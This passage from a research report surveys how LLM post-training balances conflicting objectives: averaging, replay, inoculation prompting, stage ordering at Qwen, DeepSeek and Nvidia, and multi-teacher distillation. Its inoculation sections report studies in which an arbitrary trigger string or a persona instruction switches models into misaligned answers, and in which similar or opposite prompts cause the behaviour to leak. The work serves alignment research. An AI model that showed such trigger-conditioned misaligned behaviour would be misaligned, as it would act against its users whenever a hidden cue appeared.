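| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Then law, no protection | 0 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Averaged once at the end | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Averaged four times | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10% replay | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Repeated averaging worked much better than averaging once, and came fairly close to replay without storing any old data. For Qwen, neither method reduced what the model learned about law. For Llama, both kept the maths score above its earlier level but left the score on contract terms at 0.13, the same as before any fine-tuning, so part of Llama's stability came from failing to learn something new. Replay also failed with Pythia 2.8B, which solved none of the problems in its programming test after training on mathematics and then code, compared with 13% without replay. Kleiman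 and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen training settings caused this.

The maths scores of exactly zero may exaggerate what the models lost. All three models also scored zero before any fine-tuning, which suggests the test depends partly on answer format.

Averaging cannot solve the two-weight example, no matter how many times it is repeated. Training on B moves the weights along the line from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and averaging moves them back along it, but the solution, (1, −2), is not on that line. In a real network, the gradient changes direction as the weights move, so further training from an averaged model can reach weights that a single average cannot. This may be why repeated averaging did so much better.

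### Context cues and inoculation prompting

A context cue changes the data by marking the prompt to show which objective applies, whereas the other methods restrict how the weights change.

A meaningless string of characters can serve as a cue. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with such a string in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model then gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers when it was absent, even on subjects other than code.

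Inoculation prompting uses the same idea to keep an unwanted trait out of a model's ordinary behaviour. The developer explicitly instructs the model to show the trait during training, then removes the instruction afterwards. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capitals. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered mostly in English, often in capitals.

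In a second experiment, which is close to a same-prompt conflict, half of the maths answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any cue, the trained model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%, a compromise like the one in the one-weight example. When the Spanish half was trained with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French without that instruction. But Tan and colleagues trained on both halves together, and the paired-list experiments suggest that a cue protects less when the objectives come one after the other.

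Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code and on two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment greatly reduced misaligned answers in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. This fits Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which the training signal is the gap between the model's current probability and the target. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction cuts the signal on that word from 0.99 to 0.05. Their explanation also accounts for why the wording matters. With insecure code, neither a similar instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour nor a meaningless trigger had a protective effect.

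Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, likewise found that an instruction works better if it strongly brings out the trait before training. Developers can therefore compare many candidate instructions without training a model on each one. Some traits are hard to bring out this way, though. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that its instructions often failed to elicit bad medical advice or broader misalignment, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.

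### When the cue leaks

Inoculated models can still show the trait when a prompt merely resembles the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the training set's answer format. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions gave that name in at most 1% of answers. Adding the instruction to the test prompt raised this to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced the persona at a substantial rate.

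On-policy training reduced this leakage in one test but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them. When the instruction was restored, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. After on-policy training, similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered misalignment. In a related experiment, on-policy training helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

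Marking a context with an invented token does not fully confine a behaviour to that context either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used such a token to mark a "quarantine" context and found that prompts without it could still bring out the behaviour. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with an English synonym often did so too, although the results varied widely between runs.

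One possible repair is further training on the cue itself. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a method that trains the model to give the same answers with the inoculation instruction as it gave without it. Because this method aims to remove the cue's effect, it suits cases where the cue brings out an unwanted trait, but not cases where both objectives are worth keeping.

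Separate modules protect an earlier objective more firmly. A developer can train one LoRA adapter for each objective and load only the one that applies. Training the second adapter then leaves the first unchanged, and the two can give opposite answers to the same prompt. But a person or another program must still use information about the context to choose which adapter to load. Separate modules also prevent what is learned for one objective from helping with the other.

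### Predictions for Rights and Family

*The Neural Tangent Kernel of Alignment* tested none of these methods, so the predictions are inferences. They concern Setup A, in which Tamuly trained the model towards universalism in Rights and then towards relativism in Family. The numbers are based on the assumptions that each domain is a single direction in weight space, the kernel is fixed, and phase 2 has the same amount of training.

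| Protection in phase 2 | Net change in Rights | Net change in Family |
|---|---|---|
| None (observed) | −2.49 | +0.38 |
| Projection (predicted) | −3.04 | +0.09 |
| One equal average at the end (predicted) | −2.77 | −0.60 |

Projection would keep all of the shift in Rights but slow learning in Family. Training on Rights moved Family 52% as far as it moved Rights, and training on Family moved Rights 28% as far as it moved Family. The product of these two ratios is 0.146, which is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. Projection would remove that share of Family's movement, so Family would gain 1.67 in phase 2 instead of 1.96, and about 17% more training would make up the difference.

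Averaging would halve the changes from phase 2. Rights would lose only 0.28 of its earlier shift, but Family would gain 0.98, less than the 1.58 it lost in phase 1. Family would still be more universalist than before any training, the opposite of what phase 2 was meant to achieve.

EWC should also protect Rights, and a stronger penalty should protect it more. How much EWC hinders learning on Family would depend on how many weights matter to Family but not to Rights. If the two domains use largely the same weights, EWC could slow learning on Family more than projection would, because it resists changes to each weight that is important to Rights, even when the effects of those changes on Rights would cancel out.

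Replaying Rights pairs might push the model further towards universalism instead of just holding Rights in place, because the DPO loss has no target margin. Rights could end up below −3.04, and the spillover would make relativism harder to teach in Family. A penalty on changes to the Rights margins would hold them in place better. *Selective Generalization* includes a similar method among its seven for preserving alignment, a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. But the relativist answers here are so improbable that a change in their probability would hardly affect the KL divergence.

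The model can already use a question's subject as a cue, since Rights and Family questions differ. An inoculation instruction could strengthen that cue. If the Family prompts in phase 2 told the model to defer to local culture on every subject, training might affect its answers on Rights less. Its answers on Family could still become more relativist on prompts without the instruction, just as Tan and colleagues' models kept their narrow behaviour. But if the instruction worked too well, the model would take the relativist stance only on prompts that included the instruction.

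Tan and colleagues tested inoculation only with SFT, so it is also unclear whether it works with DPO. DPO compares the model with a reference model that sees the same prompt, so a prompt that makes the relativist answer more likely would not reduce the factor of β/2 that scales both signals at the start of training. An experiment should therefore measure the margins in both domains with the instruction, without it, and with instructions that resemble or contradict it.

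## How do developers arrange their training stages?

Some developers train a model on one objective after another and accept small losses in earlier skills, some merge several objectives into one stage, and some train separate copies and then combine them. Several developers adopted the last approach in 2026. When developers publish scores for each stage, the scores for earlier skills usually fall by a few points at most, but the published scores rarely measure the model's values.

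### Qwen3 and an accepted loss

Alibaba's Qwen team trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages after pretraining (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). SFT first taught the models to write out long chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 questions with checkable answers then improved that reasoning. A second round of SFT taught the models to answer without reasoning when asked to. General reinforcement learning came last and covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and giving answers that people prefer.

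The table shows scores for the 32-billion-parameter model when it reasons before answering.

| Test | After reasoning training | After second SFT | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Strict instructions (IFEval) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
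| Preferred answers (Arena-Hard) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Tool use | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Noticing false premises | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The model lost 3% of its starting score in mathematics and 4% in programming, while most of its other skills improved. The team accepted these losses for the sake of versatility, and suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills. Most of the loss in mathematics came from SFT, but programming lost slightly more during reinforcement learning, so the training method alone does not explain the pattern. Both losses occurred even though the second round of SFT used a form of replay, in which the reasoning examples were the model's own answers to questions from the first stage.

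That round also trained the model to respond to the same question in two conflicting ways, with a long chain of reasoning in one mode and an immediate answer in the other. The team resolved the conflict by adding a flag to the prompt to show which mode it wanted. On a test of switching modes mid-conversation, the model scored 88.7 after this round and 98.9 after general training.

However, the cue did not make the two modes independent. Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) note in *Nemotron-Cascade* that the Qwen team later went back to separate models, and that the dedicated reasoning models did significantly better than the combined ones. Wang's team avoided most of this gap in an 8-billion-parameter model by teaching it both modes together, often with two answers to the same prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, it scored 83.6 on AIME 2024, compared with 83.8 for a model trained only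 to reason.

### One merged stage

DeepSeek combined several training objectives in one stage for the model it describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists generated training data for a single model, which performed only slightly worse than they did. The combined stage then used reinforcement learning to train that model on reasoning, agent tasks (which take many steps and use tools) and human preferences, which eliminated the remaining difference in performance.

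DeepSeek says it merges its training stages because a single stage balances the domains and avoids the catastrophic forgetting common in multi-stage training. It gives no scores with this claim, but merging should protect skills as replay does, by keeping every domain in the training data.

Merging stages can slow training because a mixed batch finishes only when its slowest task does. A program can check a mathematical answer almost at once, whereas software has to run against tests. Nvidia therefore merged only part of the training in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The first stage covers all the tasks with checkable answers, partly to keep performance on individual tasks from dropping. Software engineering follows in a separate stage because its answers take much longer to generate, and training on human preferences comes last.

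Mixing domains in one training stage doesn't always help. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on science questions, tool use and structured output together and saw no loss on any of their tests. But when they added other domains to a later stage on very long documents, scores on unrelated tests fell, so they trained on long documents separately.

### Does reinforcement learning in sequence do harm?

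Wang and colleagues argue that later training stages rarely degrade skills learned in earlier ones. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained their models on human preferences, strict instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering, in that order. Over this sequence, the 8-billion-parameter model improved on all 13 tests for which they report scores before and after. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 83.6 to 89.5, and its IFEval score from 70.8 to 90.2. These scores compare only the start and end of the sequence, so a skill could have peaked partway through and then declined.

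They give several reasons for this resistance. The model trains on its own answers, so it keeps practising old behaviour that still earns a reward. The reward also doesn't depend on exact wording, and the rewards in different domains favour many of the same qualities, such as accuracy. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a model training on programming problems does not practise giving advice or refusing harmful requests.

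Wang and colleagues also kept the domains separate. They removed mathematics from the preference stage after finding that including it lowered performance on AIME 2025 by 2%. They expect forgetting when two rewards conflict sharply on similar prompts, for example if one favours short answers and the other detailed steps.

In a milder case from their own results, training on human preferences improved nearly every score but lowered the one on IFEval, which tests strict requirements such as word limits. They attribute the drop to overlap between the training and test prompts, and to a reward for qualities that people like but that can conflict with the prompt's rules. The next stage, which trained on strict instructions, raised the IFEval score above its level before the drop.

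Nvidia reversed the order of these two stages in the successor model, a 30-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues found that training on instructions could make answers less appealing to people, while their new version of preference training had almost no effect on instruction-following. They therefore trained on instructions first and used preference training later to repair the damage. On IFBench, another test of instruction-following, the model scored 83.1% after the first stage of reinforcement learning and 82.9% in its final form, after six more stages.

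Yang and colleagues still describe reinforcement learning in separate stages as highly resistant to forgetting, but they add that ordering the stages well does not eliminate drift as the number of training environments grows. For instance, some training on checkable answers shortened the model's reasoning, which could hurt its mathematics. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, is more pessimistic, warning that optimising for one objective after another can cause "cumulative degradation" of earlier skills.

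This disagreement may come partly from what each developer trained last. Qwen3 and GLM-5 were both trained on reasoning first and general behaviour afterwards, so the later training could erode their reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained general behaviour first and mathematics and programming near the end, which left little later training that could erode those skills. The models also differ in size, data and rewards, so the reports cannot show how much of the difference is due to order.

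### Distillation from several teachers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. With several teachers and on-policy training, it works like this:

1. The developer collects the teachers. They can be specialists in different domains, or copies of the student saved at earlier stages.
2. The student writes its own answer to a prompt from one domain.
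3. The teacher for that domain computes the probability it would have given each token of the student's answer.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher's probability was higher than the student's, and less likely if it was lower.

The score for each token is:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

| Token in the student's answer | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score | Effect of training |
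|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | None |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 | More likely |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.04 | −2.30 | Less likely |

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, based on the quality of the whole answer. Distillation can correct one bad token in an otherwise good answer, so each answer provides more information. Distillation's score, averaged over the student's answers, is the negative KL divergence from student to teacher, which reaches zero when the two agree.

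The GLM-5 team used distillation to restore skills from earlier training stages. After SFT, the model went through reinforcement learning on reasoning, then agent tasks, then general behaviour. In a final stage, copies of the model saved at the end of earlier stages served as teachers, and the prompts came from those teachers' training data. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage". The GLM-5 team says that this method quickly recovers earlier skills, but gives no before-and-after scores alongside this claim.

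Yang and colleagues placed distillation in the middle of their sequence, after training on instructions and on mixed domains, and used three teachers. The mathematics teacher was the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. In a test with only mathematics prompts, distillation raised the student's AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher. The first stages of reinforcement learning had therefore presumably lowered the score by about two points, which distillation restored.

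The second teacher had trained on human preferences directly after SFT. In 52 steps, distillation raised the student's score on the hard prompts in ArenaHard v2 from 71.5 to 85.5, and its creative writing score from 40.6 to 71.0. Preference training from the same starting point took 160 steps to reach 80.7 and 71.2. This is one of the few comparisons in these reports that start both methods from the same model. But the 52 steps don't include the teacher's training, and some of the gain may be new skill rather than recovery of lost skill.

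### From restoring skills to combining them

DeepSeek first recommended a merged stage of mixed reinforcement learning to avoid forgetting, but for its next model it replaced that stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists, each trained with SFT and then GRPO. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) justifies the change by citing the performance loss, distinct from forgetting, that often accompanies mixed reinforcement learning and weight merging. DeepSeek reports no direct comparison of the two designs to support either claim.

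Other developers give similar reasons. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect", in which averaging weights or running SFT on one domain after another improves some domains but worsens others. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the combined model must not trade one domain's best performance for another's. *Motif 3* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe the same plan with different sets of specialists.

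| Model | Teachers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Copies from earlier stages | Restore skills |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Two copies from earlier stages and one trained on preferences | Restore and rebalance skills |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Combine skills |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Five specialists | Combine skills |
| Motif 3 | Seven specialists | Combine skills |
| Beam | One specialist in agent tasks and one in alignment | Combine skills |

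The developers also differ in how much of a teacher's output they use. GLM-5, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Motif 3 use the teacher's probabilities only for the tokens that the student generated. DeepSeek found that this makes training noisy and often unstable, so it compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token at each position. This took considerable engineering because the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the teachers may have trillions of parameters.

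*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) warns that distillation can itself cause forgetting, because new teachers can erode what a student already knows. The paper reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier copy of the student as a teacher for subjects that no specialist covers. Order matters here too. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that learned planning tasks from three teachers in turn forgot severely unless the teachers planned in similar ways. Much of distillation's benefit may therefore come from keeping every domain in the training mix, as replay and merged training also do.

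### When the teachers disagree

Assigning each prompt to one teacher turns a conflict between teachers into a cross-domain conflict, so one student can follow each teacher on that teacher's prompts. If two teachers with opposite views scored the same prompts, the student would have to compromise. DeepSeek writes the total loss as a weighted sum of the student's KL divergences from its teachers. If the weights add up to 1, the loss on a given prompt is lowest when the student's margin between any two answers is the weighted average of the teachers' margins. With equal weights, a universalist teacher with a margin of −20 and a relativist teacher with a margin of +10 would produce a student with a margin of −5, which strongly favours the universalist answer because that teacher was more confident.

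The choice of teacher could strongly affect safety. In the Beam model, the alignment specialist learned helpfulness, safety and conversation, while the other specialist learned reasoning and agent tasks. The type of task determines which specialist supervises the student. If a harmful request arrives as an agent task, the agent specialist may score the answer. The student would then refuse only if that specialist also refuses, or if caution learned from the alignment specialist spills over to agent tasks. Such spillover is a problem when two values conflict, but it would improve safety in this case.

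The published scores could not reveal such a failure, because neither the stage-by-stage results for Qwen3 nor the main results for the two Nemotron-Cascade models include a test of safety or moral views. "Alignment" in those tables means following instructions and writing answers that a judge prefers. The closest thing to a measure of honesty is a test of whether the model notices false premises, on which Qwen3 improved at each stage.

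Outside researchers can fill part of this gap when a developer releases copies of a model from each stage, as Nvidia did for the first Nemotron-Cascade. *Coopshift* (2026) uses seven of these copies, from the pretrained model to the end of software engineering training, to study how the model's willingness to cooperate changes over training. Researchers could also use them to measure the margin between universalist and relativist answers after every stage.
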